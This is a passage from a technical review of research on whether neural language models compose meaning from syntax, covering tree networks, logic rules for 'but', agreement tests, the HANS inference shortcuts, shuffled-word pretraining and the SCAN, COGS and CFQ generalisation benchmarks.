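Averaged over 20 runs on the Stanford treebank, the tree version and the plain sequence version both scored 86.7% at classifying whole sentences as positive or negative, and the version that cut at punctuation scored 86.9%. On the five-class task, the tree version scored slightly higher than the plain sequence version (50.4% to 49.8%), but the punctuation version did at least as well (50.7%). Li and colleagues suspect that the parser helped mainly by breaking long sentences into clauses, which a list of four punctuation marks does nearly as well. Shorter pieces also help training. In their example, "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot", the error signal travels back 12 steps to reach "simple" in an ordinary recurrent network, but eight if the network handles the two clauses separately.

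Li and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the sequence networks, which trained on every labelled phrase in the treebank. A parser had decided where those phrases began and ended, so the networks got some grammatical information from the training data. An older set of film reviews, with labels for whole sentences only, removes this advantage. The sequence version was ahead there too, 79.0% to 77.4%.

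Trees clearly helped on one of their tasks, naming the relation between two nouns in a sentence, such as a kitchen being part of an apartment. The tree LSTM scored 76.7% and the best sequence version 75.2%. Li and colleagues explain that a tree can bring two words together early even when many others stand between them.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, then tried trees built without grammar. A balanced tree keeps cutting the sentence in half until single words are left. For "the script is not very good at all", the first cut falls between "not" and "very good", so "not" is combined with "the script is" before it is combined with the phrase it negates. A right-branching tree joins the last two words, then adds the word before them, and so on back to the start. The researchers compared these trees with real parse trees on ten tasks and ran each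 experiment five times.

The trees without grammar did as well or better on nearly all of them. On Amazon product reviews rated on a five-star scale, balanced trees scored 49.7% and parse trees 49.6%. On the same kind of reviews sorted into positive and negative, parse trees led by 88.0% to 87.8%. In translation from English to Chinese, right-branching trees beat parse trees by 23.1 to 22.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Balanced trees even beat parse trees on the noun-relation data, by 69.6% to 68.6%, though Li and colleagues had used a different set-up, giving their networks only the path through the parse tree between the two nouns.

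Shi and colleagues attribute the balanced tree's success to its shape. In a 32-word sentence, every word is five steps from the top of a balanced tree, while in a left-branching tree the first word is 31 steps away. When they generated random trees of varying depth, the shallower ones did better on all three tasks they tried. They say they aren't claiming parse trees are useless. Neither they nor Li and colleagues reported separate results for negated sentences, so parse trees may have helped there without the benefit showing in the averages. But the two studies do show that we can't infer from a tree network's good average that the tree was responsible.

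Parse trees can even be a disadvantage. On Iyyer and colleagues' second task, answering history quiz questions, a recursive network with parse trees beat the averaging network by 73.7% to 71.8%. When they added sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, the averaging network rose to 77.1% and the recursive one only to 73.9%, possibly because the sentence structures differ so much (quiz questions often open with phrases like "Identify this British author…", which almost never appear in Wikipedia articles).

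More recent work has added parse trees to transformers, with mixed results. Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, trained small language models to produce the brackets of a parse tree along with the words. Sixteen versions also computed a vector for each phrase from the vectors of its parts. On a set of grammar tests, a plain transformer scored 64.1, one that produced brackets without computing phrase vectors scored 73.1, and the best of the sixteen scored 82.4. Four of the sixteen scored lower than the plain transformer. The plain transformer predicted text best, although the method of measurement puts tree models at a disadvantage.

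That advantage on grammar doesn't carry over to everything else. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to a billion weights on up to about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Brackets make a text longer and so give a model more steps of computation, whatever the brackets mean, so they included a control model with meaningless "pause" tokens between the words. At the largest size, the best tree model and the pause model had similar average scores on 11 ordinary tasks, such as answering questions, while the tree models stayed ahead on grammar. Explicit structure therefore still teaches a network something about structure, but it is doubtful that it makes the network more useful at that scale, and the largest current systems are much bigger.

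### Writing a rule for "but" into a network

Besides using parse trees to determine which words a network combines, researchers can specify part of the result. Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) did this in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, using the rule that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B. They added the rule to a convolutional network that Yoon Kim had published in 2014. That network slides filters along the sentence, each of which responds to certain patterns in a window of a few words, and keeps only the strongest response of each filter. It can recognise "not bad" inside a window, but it discards the position of the strongest response, so it has little information about whether "wonderful" came before or after "but".

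Hu and colleagues used the rule in two ways. Projection corrects the network's output. Let p be the probability that the network gives to a label y for the whole sentence, and let r be a number from 0 to 1 for how well that label fits the rule. The corrected probability q is

q(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(−C(1 − r(y))),

where C sets the strength of the rule and the sign ∝ means that the results are then scaled to add up to 1. To find r, the network classifies clause B by itself. If it gives B a probability b of being positive, then r is (1 + b)/2 for the label "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative".

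For example, the network might give "The jokes are old, but the cast is wonderful" a 30% chance of being positive and its second clause a 90% chance. Hu and colleagues set C to 6, so the correction multiplies the odds of "positive" by exp(6 × (0.9 − 0.5)), or about 11. This raises the odds from about 0.43 to 4.7, and the probability from 30% to 83%. If the network had given the second clause a 50% chance, the correction would have changed nothing.

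Distillation tries to get the rule into the weights. At every step of training, projection turns the current network (the "student") into a corrected version (the "teacher"). The student then learns from two targets at once, the correct label and the teacher's output:

loss = (1 − π) · (error against the label) + π · (error against the teacher).

The share π starts near zero, because the teacher is no better than the student at first, and grows during training. If distillation works, the finished student follows the rule for "but" on its own. Projection adds a hand-written composition rule, in the tradition of Moilanen and Pulman, to the end of a learned network, whereas distillation would teach the network itself to compose.

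Hu and colleagues reported that most of the improvement came from distillation, which raised accuracy on the treebank from 87.2% to 88.8%. Projection alone gave 87.9%, and the two together gave 89.3%.

### One hundred random seeds

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained Kim's network 100 times on the treebank's sentence labels and changed only the seed. Accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 87.2%, so the best run classified about 68 more test sentences correctly than the worst.

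They then ran Hu and colleagues' own code with 100 seeds for each version, this time with phrase labels as in the original experiment. The figures are the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | Hu and colleagues, all sentences | Average of 100 seeds, all sentences | Average of 100 seeds, "but" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87.2 | 87.7 | 80.3 |
| Distillation | 88.8 | 88.0 | 82.2 |
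| Projection | 87.9 | 88.7 | 89.6 |
| Both | 89.3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Distillation added 0.3 points instead of 1.6, and a negligible amount once projection was in place. Projection added about a point overall and more than nine points on the sentences it was designed for.

Simple arithmetic might have raised doubts about the original gain of 1.6 points, which means 29 more correct answers on the 1,821 test sentences. About 210 of those sentences have the "A but B" form, and the network without the rule gets roughly 41 of them wrong. If the rule helped only where it applies, distillation would have had to correct about 70% of those errors, but on average it corrected four.

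So the rule was useful, but the network didn't learn it. Projection works because it applies the rule at the end, overriding the network's answer. When Hu and colleagues' method used the network without projection, most of the benefit disappeared.

The spread between seeds also casts doubt on the earlier comparisons of sentiment networks. The tensor network beat word-pair counting by 2.3 points, and the averaging network beat the tensor network by 0.9. Other designs may vary less than Kim's, but a single run of each can't show that differences of this size come from the design rather than the seed. Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they used 20 runs, and they found almost no difference.

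### Pretrained vectors instead of a rule

Krishna and colleagues also tried giving the network word vectors that depend on context. GloVe and similar methods assign one fixed vector to each word. ELMo, a recurrent language model trained on millions of sentences, produces a vector for each word in its context, so "wonderful" can have a different vector after "but" than before it. They passed ELMo's vectors to Kim's network and trained both together on the sentence labels, without any rule for "but". The figures are again averages over 100 seeds.

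| Version | All sentences (%) | "But" sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vectors | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary vectors and distillation | 86.1 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary vectors and projection | 86.5 | 83.4 |
| ELMo | 88.9 | 86.5 |
| ELMo and projection | 89.0 | 87.2 |

ELMo improved accuracy on "but" sentences more than the rule about "but" did, and adding the rule to ELMo made no statistically significant difference. Judging from the published figures, ELMo also raised accuracy on negated sentences without "but" from about 81% to 88%. About 32 of the roughly 53 extra sentences that the ELMo version got right contained a "but" structure or a negation, although such sentences make up only a quarter of the test set.

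Two further measurements suggest that the ELMo version had come to treat the clauses differently. Its predictions on "but" sentences were already about twice as close as the ordinary version's to those the rule would produce (0.13 against 0.27, on a standard measure of the distance between probabilities). In the examples that Krishna and colleagues plotted, the vectors of the words before "but" had become similar to one another, and so had the vectors of the words after it. This grouping was weaker in ELMo before training on sentiment, and absent from the ordinary vectors.

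ELMo may implicitly learn the logic rule, as Krishna and colleagues conclude, but "trust whatever comes after 'but'" is a crude rule that a network can follow without modelling how the two clauses relate. ELMo also differs from the ordinary vectors in several ways, including the amount of training text and the size of the network, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The experiment does show that pretraining on raw text can produce a structural effect that people had thought they needed to write in by hand, and can produce it more strongly than the hand-written rule does.

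### Sentences that people disagree about

All these accuracies depend on each sentence having a correct label. Krishna and colleagues checked the labels of the 447 test sentences with a "but" structure or a negation. They had nine people, instead of the treebank's three, rate each sentence as negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). Most of the raters were paid crowd workers, but seven unpaid helpers, including two of the researchers, contributed some of the ratings.

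Many of the sentences had no clear sentiment. For "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious", seven of the nine raters chose neutral, one positive and one negative. Sometimes the new raters contradicted the treebank. One sentence praises the performances of De Niro and McDormand and then complains that the story sabotages them. The treebank lists it as positive, but five of the nine raters called it negative and only one called it positive.

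The researchers then set a threshold for agreement. At a threshold of 0.66, for instance, a sentence counts as positive if its average rating is above 0.66, negative if it is below 0.34, and neutral otherwise. They removed the neutral sentences and measured accuracy on the rest.

| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.66 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences, of 447 | 10 | 70 | 95 | 234 |
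| Sentences rated opposite to their treebank label | 15 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy with ordinary vectors (%) | 81.3 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
| Accuracy with ELMo (%) | 87.6 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 93.1 |

The strictest threshold keeps only sentences on which at most one of the nine people chose neutral and nobody chose the opposite side. Fewer than half of the sentences pass. The network with ordinary vectors still gets one in eight of those wrong, so ambiguity explains only some of its errors with "but" and "not". ELMo leads by five to seven points at every threshold.

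Projection, the hand-written rule, by contrast, helps less on "but" sentences as the threshold rises, and above about 0.85 it lowers accuracy on average. Its gain of several points therefore came mostly from sentences on which readers are divided. For those sentences, following the second clause may be a good way to predict how three people voted in 2013 without capturing what the sentence means.

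## Tests of syntax: verb agreement, word overlap and shuffled sentences

A network can apply "not" to the right phrase only if it identifies which words belong together. Film reviews are a poor test of this, because a network that averages its word vectors does about as well on them as one with a parse tree. Researchers have tested it more directly with sentences whose grammar determines the correct answer.

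### Agreement with a distant subject

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used such sentences in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* to test whether a recurrent network makes the verb agree with the subject or with the most recent noun. They call "cabinet" an attractor, a noun that stands between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

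Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM to predict, from the words before a present-tense verb, whether the verb would be singular or plural. The network had no parse trees or labels showing which nouns were plural. They used 9% of the sentences for training and kept 90% for testing, so that even rare constructions would appear often enough to measure.

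The network was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, but a version that received only the common nouns was wrong in just 4.2%, so most sentences hardly require syntax. The difference is clearer in sentences with attractors. The full network's error rate was 4.1% with one attractor and 17.6% with four. With four, the nouns-only versions did worse than chance, with error rates as high as 84%. Always agreeing with the latest noun would have been wrong every time. The full network had therefore learned a good deal about structure, though it relied heavily on small grammatical words. With one attractor inside a relative clause, its error rate was 9.9% when a word like "that" introduced the clause ("the landmarks that this article lists here are…") and 25% when the word was missing.

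This network had trained only on agreement. Linzen and colleagues also trained one to predict the next word, then compared the probabilities it gave to the two forms of the verb. It chose the wrong form 6.78% of the time overall and did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google, with about a billion weights, still chose the wrong form in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that a network needs more direct supervision than word prediction to learn agreement.

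Results from transformers overturned that conclusion. *Does BERT agree?* (2019) reports that BERT, a transformer that Google pretrained mainly to fill in missing words, chose the right form in 94.3% of test items across 26 languages. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) report in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* that RoBERTa, a later version of the same design, scored 91% on Linzen and colleagues' sentences. Both models have an advantage over the LSTM because they also use the words after the verb. But recent large models that process text only from left to right get basic agreement right too. All the models tested in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) gave the correct verb a higher probability than the wrong one.

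In the same 2026 experiments, the models still showed a trace of the old error. They gave a wrong plural verb after a singular subject about five times the probability (2.4 bits less surprisal) if the noun in between was plural. People tend to make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks syntax.

Models do worse on nonsense sentences. Sinha and colleagues found that RoBERTa was only 69% accurate on sentences with randomly substituted words, with large differences between runs. *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) likewise found that attractors begin to mislead BERT once a sentence stops making sense. Some of the success on ordinary sentences may therefore come from learned associations between particular nouns and verbs, such as "keys" and "lie".

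Small language models also pass through cruder rules before they learn agreement. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed models with 14 million to 410 million weights through training, with ten runs of each size. At first the models almost always preferred "is" to "are", because "is" is more common. Next they matched the verb to the word just before it, so accuracy fell sharply when a plural noun came between a singular subject and its verb. Only later did they improve on every type of sentence. The average score rose gradually for most of this period, which hid the fall. Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models finally learn a general rule or a set of cues that take in more and more of the preceding words.

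### Three shortcuts for deciding what follows

Agreement shows that a network can find the subject, but it doesn't show that the network uses the subject to work out what a sentence means. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The usual training set, MNLI, has 392,702 pairs of sentences, each with the label "entailment" (the second follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral". McCoy and colleagues suspected that networks were learning three shortcuts from it:

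- **Word overlap:** the second sentence follows if all its words occur in the first. This wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the second sentence follows if it is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the second sentence follows if it is a complete phrase in the first one's parse tree. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

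Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. It has 2,158 training pairs that fit the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A network can get these 133 right by also learning to treat an unmatched "not" as a sign of contradiction, and still rely on overlap everywhere else.

The test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs made from 30 templates. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong one for the rest. McCoy and colleagues trained four networks on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where random guessing would score 50%. Each of the last three columns of the table covers only the pairs on which one of the shortcuts fails.

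| Network | MNLI (%) | Overlap fails (%) | Subsequence fails (%) | Constituent fails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words with attention | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| LSTM | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Network with parse trees | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four networks scored at least 93% where the shortcuts give the right answer, so they were answering "entailment" to nearly everything. BERT scored 0% on passives like the one about the doctor and the actor, and 0% when the subject and object were swapped. People also made mistakes, with crowd workers scoring 76% and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they weren't using the shortcuts.

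BERT can probably tell who paid whom, since it handles agreement well and agreement requires telling subjects from other nouns. McCoy and colleagues argue that training on MNLI didn't teach it that the difference matters for inference. To check, they added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, none of them in the test set. BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% in every category. The bag-of-words network still got only 26% of the pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer right, as expected, since it has no information about word order.

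Near-perfect scores after such training could come from memorizing the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also tried leaving some templates out of the training. BERT then got 97% right on one type it hadn't seen ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" doesn't imply "The doctors saw the manager"). On passives it scored 0%, both when the second sentence followed from the first and when it didn't. Another dataset had pairs such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" and the same sentence with the animals swapped. There, the extra training raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. These results suggest that BERT learned something broader than the templates, but not a general rule about who does what to whom.

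### The same network, trained a hundred times

These figures for BERT come from one training run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, and from 0% to 66% on simple swaps of subject and object. No run got more than 4% of the passives right.

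A best score of 55% is better than guessing, because every run also got at least 93% right on pairs where overlap gives the correct answer. The best runs were therefore telling the two kinds of pair apart much of the time. The differences between runs did not show up in their MNLI scores. Sentiment networks had also varied with the random seed, but that variation did show up in the benchmark score.

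BERT still fails this way with ordinary training. In *UNMASK* (2026), a standard BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI but only 9.5% on examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. A method that searches for shortcuts and discourages the network from using them raised the score on those examples to 54% and lowered MNLI accuracy by about one point, though results still varied a lot between runs.

Language models have also been tested on HANS through prompts, without training on MNLI, with different results. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion weights scored 51.6% on HANS as a whole with no worked examples in the prompt, and 73.2% when more were added. Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). When the researchers amplified the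 attention heads that help link a word like "what" to the distant verb it belongs with, the score rose to 54.9%. The gain is small, but it suggests that the model has some syntactic mechanisms that it doesn't fully use on this task.

Neither result is a good guide to the strongest current systems, which are far more capable. Researchers rarely run inference benchmarks on large language models, as *Lost in Inference* (2024) points out, so it is hard to tell from HANS when the failure disappeared, or whether it has disappeared completely. Overlap still seems to matter for medium-sized models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, tended to do worse on inference about metaphors when the two sentences had less wording in common. This is only a correlation, and the pairs with less overlap also tended to be longer.

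Some benchmark builders now check for the word-overlap shortcut themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference test about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that overlap alone predicts the three labels with an F1 score of 57% on the unfiltered data and 40% on the filtered, hard version.

### Shuffled sentences

A more drastic test of whether a task needs syntax is to shuffle the words. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) did this with tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests that includes the Stanford treebank's film reviews, using sentences that BERT and two similar models had classified correctly. On five of the six yes-or-no tasks, 75% to 90% of the models' answers stayed the same after shuffling. On the sixth, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to chance.

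For the film reviews, 84% of the correct answers stayed correct after shuffling. A model still classified the scrambled sentence "'s thrilling film are performances the" as positive with full confidence. Most people would surely call it positive too, so insensitivity to order isn't always a mistake. Pham and colleagues estimate that a single important word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels in this test.

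Their result on pairs of questions is harder to excuse. The models had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates, and Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns in one of them. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models kept 87% of their answers. Half of the original pairs were not duplicates, so "no" was still the right answer for them after the swap. Even if the models kept all of those answers, they must still have labelled as duplicates about 74% of the pairs that were duplicates before the swap.

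These models had seen normal word order in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues removed it there too, by pretraining RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order. They then trained it on each task with normal sentences. They also pretrained a version on normal text without position embeddings, the vectors that give a transformer each word's position. The table gives accuracy in percent.

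| Test | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | No positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| Paraphrases with swapped words (PAWS) | 94.5 | 89.7 | 57.2 |
| Agreement, Linzen and colleagues' sentences | 91.2 | 59.0 | not tested |

The average loss on the ordinary tasks was 3.3 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together, and that the model can learn whatever word order a task needs during later training. On the agreement test, which involved no later training, the shuffled model scored not far above chance. A model with a poor grasp of syntax can thus score 90% on film reviews, so that task doesn't require much syntax. Normally pretrained models do still learn syntax, as their 91% on the agreement test shows.

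On the nonsense sentences in the agreement test, however, the shuffled model scored 68%, almost the same as the normal one. Scores varied too much between runs to support a firm conclusion, but the result fits the suspicion that normal models rely partly on familiar combinations of words.

### Tasks that do need word order

The models trained on shuffled sentences encoded more information about word order than they appeared to. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 80% of the time with the model trained on normal sentences, 72% with the one trained on shuffled sentences and 50% with the model that had no position information.

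Part of the explanation is that Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words before RoBERTa split the rarer ones into pieces. The pieces of each word therefore stayed together and in order, which was enough to teach the model that neighbouring positions are related. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. "Shuffled" pretraining thus removed much less order than the name suggests, so we can't conclude from the small losses on GLUE that order is useless.

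Ravishankar and colleagues then ran the same models on harder tasks. Two of the tasks showed the familiar pattern, with an average loss of 1.75 points from shuffled pretraining, but on a larger group the average loss was 8.1. In one task from this group, the model has to identify who "he" is in sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Both names fit equally well with the other words, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. Accuracy fell from 73.5% to 62.9%, no better than that of the model without positions (63.1%). On ReCoRD, a reading test, the score fell from 73.5 to 61.1. The builders of ReCoRD and of WinoGrande, another pronoun test with a large gap, had filtered out questions that a model could answer from surface cues.

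Here, later training on normal sentences didn't make up the loss. This contradicts the strongest reading of Sinha and colleagues' result, that models can learn all they need to know about word order from the task itself.

Word order matters most when models predict words. In *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026), fully scrambling the input reduced two multilingual models' accuracy at guessing missing words to nearly zero in every language tested. The models had been using word order, even though the classification tasks in GLUE seldom showed it. Scrambled text is also unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop may come from its unfamiliarity.

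Newer language models still have trouble restoring the order of scrambled text. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested them on 3,543 Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions with the characters scrambled. The models often explained an expression correctly but failed to restore its order, a task people can often do. Because each expression has one conventional order, a model may recognise it from its characters and recall the meaning of the whole expression without composing it from the parts.

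## New combinations of known words: the SCAN and COGS tests

Researchers can rule out that a network has memorised a phrase by inventing a small language, training the network on part of it and testing it on combinations held back from training. Lake and Baroni (2017) did this in *Generalization without Systematicity* with SCAN, a set of 20,910 written commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out.

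### One command, step by step

SCAN has 13 words and six actions (WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN). Its grammar handles "run and turn around right" as follows:

1. The command splits at "and" into "run" and "turn around right".
2. "Run" means RUN.
3. "Around right" means making a full circle in four right turns and doing the verb's action after each one, so "jump around right" is RTURN JUMP four times over. "Turn" adds no action of its own, so "turn around right" is RTURN RTURN RTURN RTURN.
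4. "And" puts the second part's actions after the first part's, which gives RUN RTURN RTURN RTURN RTURN.

In Montague's terms, the semantic operation G for "and" joins two action sequences, the one for "after" joins them in reverse order, and the one for "twice" repeats a sequence. Scope is also fixed: "twice" applies only to its own side of an "and", so "jump and run twice" means JUMP RUN RUN. Researchers therefore know the right composition function exactly in SCAN, whereas with film reviews they could only estimate it from people's ratings.

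### Three ways to divide the commands

Lake and Baroni trained 180 recurrent designs from scratch, five times each. In every design, one network reads the command into a vector and a second produces the actions. The table gives the percentage of test commands for which the actions were right.

| Test commands | Best design for this test | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8 | 99.7 |
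| Commands that need more actions than any in training | 20.8 | 13.8 |
| Longer commands with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Longer commands with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2 | 0.08 |

The best overall design still reached about 93% on the random split after training on only 4% of the commands. But random splits leave little that is really new in the test, so a network could do well by joining familiar halves of commands. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every command without "and" or "after" that appeared in the test, alone or as half of a longer command, had already occurred in training about eight times on average.

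The failure on longer sequences is hard to interpret. The networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and were tested on sequences of 24 or more, so a network might compose correctly but end its output too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the networks to produce the right number of actions, the best design's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The "jump" split is the cleanest test of a composition function because it rules out most such explanations for failure. The networks had learned that "jump" means JUMP, and they had seen "twice" with "walk", "run" and "look" in many commands. "Jump twice" is no longer than "walk twice" and has the same grammar. A network that had learned "twice" as an operation that repeats any action it receives would need no further training to handle "jump twice". The networks' almost total failure suggests that they had learned only how "twice" works with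 particular verbs.

The result for "turn left" is only weak evidence against this, because that test is easier than it looks. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to "walk left", "jump around left" and many other commands, so the networks were trained on many sequences containing it, whereas JUMP occurred only as the answer to "jump". Even the network that did well on "turn left" made odd mistakes, such as getting "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.

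Lake and Baroni also compared the vectors that the network computed for different commands, using a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73, but the command closest to "jump" scored only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. Lake and Baroni concede that this may be too much to expect of a machine, since arguably nothing in the training data showed that "jump" was the same sort of word as "walk". They then added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the other longer "jump" commands was 38.3% with eight added and 88.4% with 32. This gradual rise looks more like growing familiarity with the word than the discovery of a rule.

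*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) addressed the same objection by testing new combinations of words that had all appeared in longer training commands. One test asks for "jump around right" after training on "jump around left" and "walk right". The results supported Lake and Baroni's conclusion. A later review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), reports that recurrent networks reached 12.5% accuracy on a split of this kind and 100% on the random split, and describes their generalisation as "fuzzy, similarity-based".

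Small transformers also do poorly. Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025) rewrote the commands as templates with empty slots before training in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, which should make the shared patterns easier to find. Their transformer still got only 47.8% of the "jump" commands right and about 20% of those with "around right".

A high score on SCAN would not prove much either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) shows that simple networks can do well on new verbs without access to the actions they have already produced. In real language, the words of an answer depend on one another far more than SCAN's actions do.

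Lake and Baroni therefore tried a small version of the "jump" test in translation from English to French. They added the sentence "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times to the training data and then tested the invented adjective in eight new sentences, three of them negated. The network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It failed on "I am not daxy" and the other two negations, although the training data had included such sentence patterns with about 22 other adjectives or phrases on average. It translated all eight sentences correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions. The test was very small, but it suggests that a network that translates "not" correctly before some words can still fail when the next word is new to that position.

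### From English sentences to logical forms

SCAN covers very little English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a larger test in which a network has to convert English sentences into logical forms, which spell out who did what to whom. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are word positions in the sentence, counting from zero, so x1 is the hedgehog, x2 is the eating and x4 is the cake. The agent is the one who eats, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk stands for "the".

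COGS tests both lexical and structural generalisation. In one lexical case, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test. "The baby liked the hedgehog" becomes

`*baby(x1); *hedgehog(x4); like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

In one structural case, phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training and as subjects in the test. "The cake on the table burned" becomes

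`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The part with "nmod" shows that "on the table" modifies "cake". As in "The keys to the cabinet are", the noun next to the verb is not its subject; the subject of "burned" is "cake".

COGS has 18 lexical and three structural cases, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Two of the three structural cases nest phrases more deeply than in training, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced". An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected logical form exactly. Kim and Linzen trained a small transformer from scratch, first with one example of each key word, such as "hedgehog", and then with 100. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

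| Test sentences | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of sentence as in training | 96 | 94 |
| Noun seen only as subject, now object ("hedgehog") | 31 | 86 |
| Noun seen only as object, now subject ("cockroach") | 87 | 86 |
| Verb seen only in the active, now passive | 99 | 99 |
| Name seen only by itself, now object ("Paula") | 0 | 23 |
| Average of the 18 lexical cases | 41 | 73 |
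| Average of the three structural cases | 0 | 0 |

The transformer scored 35% overall on new combinations with one example and 63% with 100. Recurrent networks scored 16% to 32% with one example, despite 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence. Making the transformer about five times larger didn't help, though its runs varied so much that the comparison is weak evidence.

Giving the networks more examples of a word helped them handle that word in new positions but did not help them handle phrases in new positions. Kim and Linzen conclude that combining structures is harder for these networks than fitting a word into a known structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the lexical cases in COGS amount to filling slots in fixed templates. A network could get all of them right without a general way to build phrases from other phrases.

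### Measuring how new a combination is

In both tests, the designers chose which combinations to hold back. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) replaced that choice with a calculation in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, each of which the network must turn into a database query. A program generated the questions from a list of rules. Single rules are called "atoms" and combinations of rules are called "compounds". If the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has only familiar atoms, but "who" with "produced" is a new compound.

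To compare the training and test questions, let pₖ be the share of item k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data. Then

divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α).

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have nothing in common. For atoms, α is 0.5, so the shares have to be similar for the divergence to be low. For compounds, α is 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training at all matters much more than how often it occurs. A compound that is 100 times rarer in training than in the test still contributes 63% as much to the sum as it would with equal shares, compared with 10% if α were 0.5.

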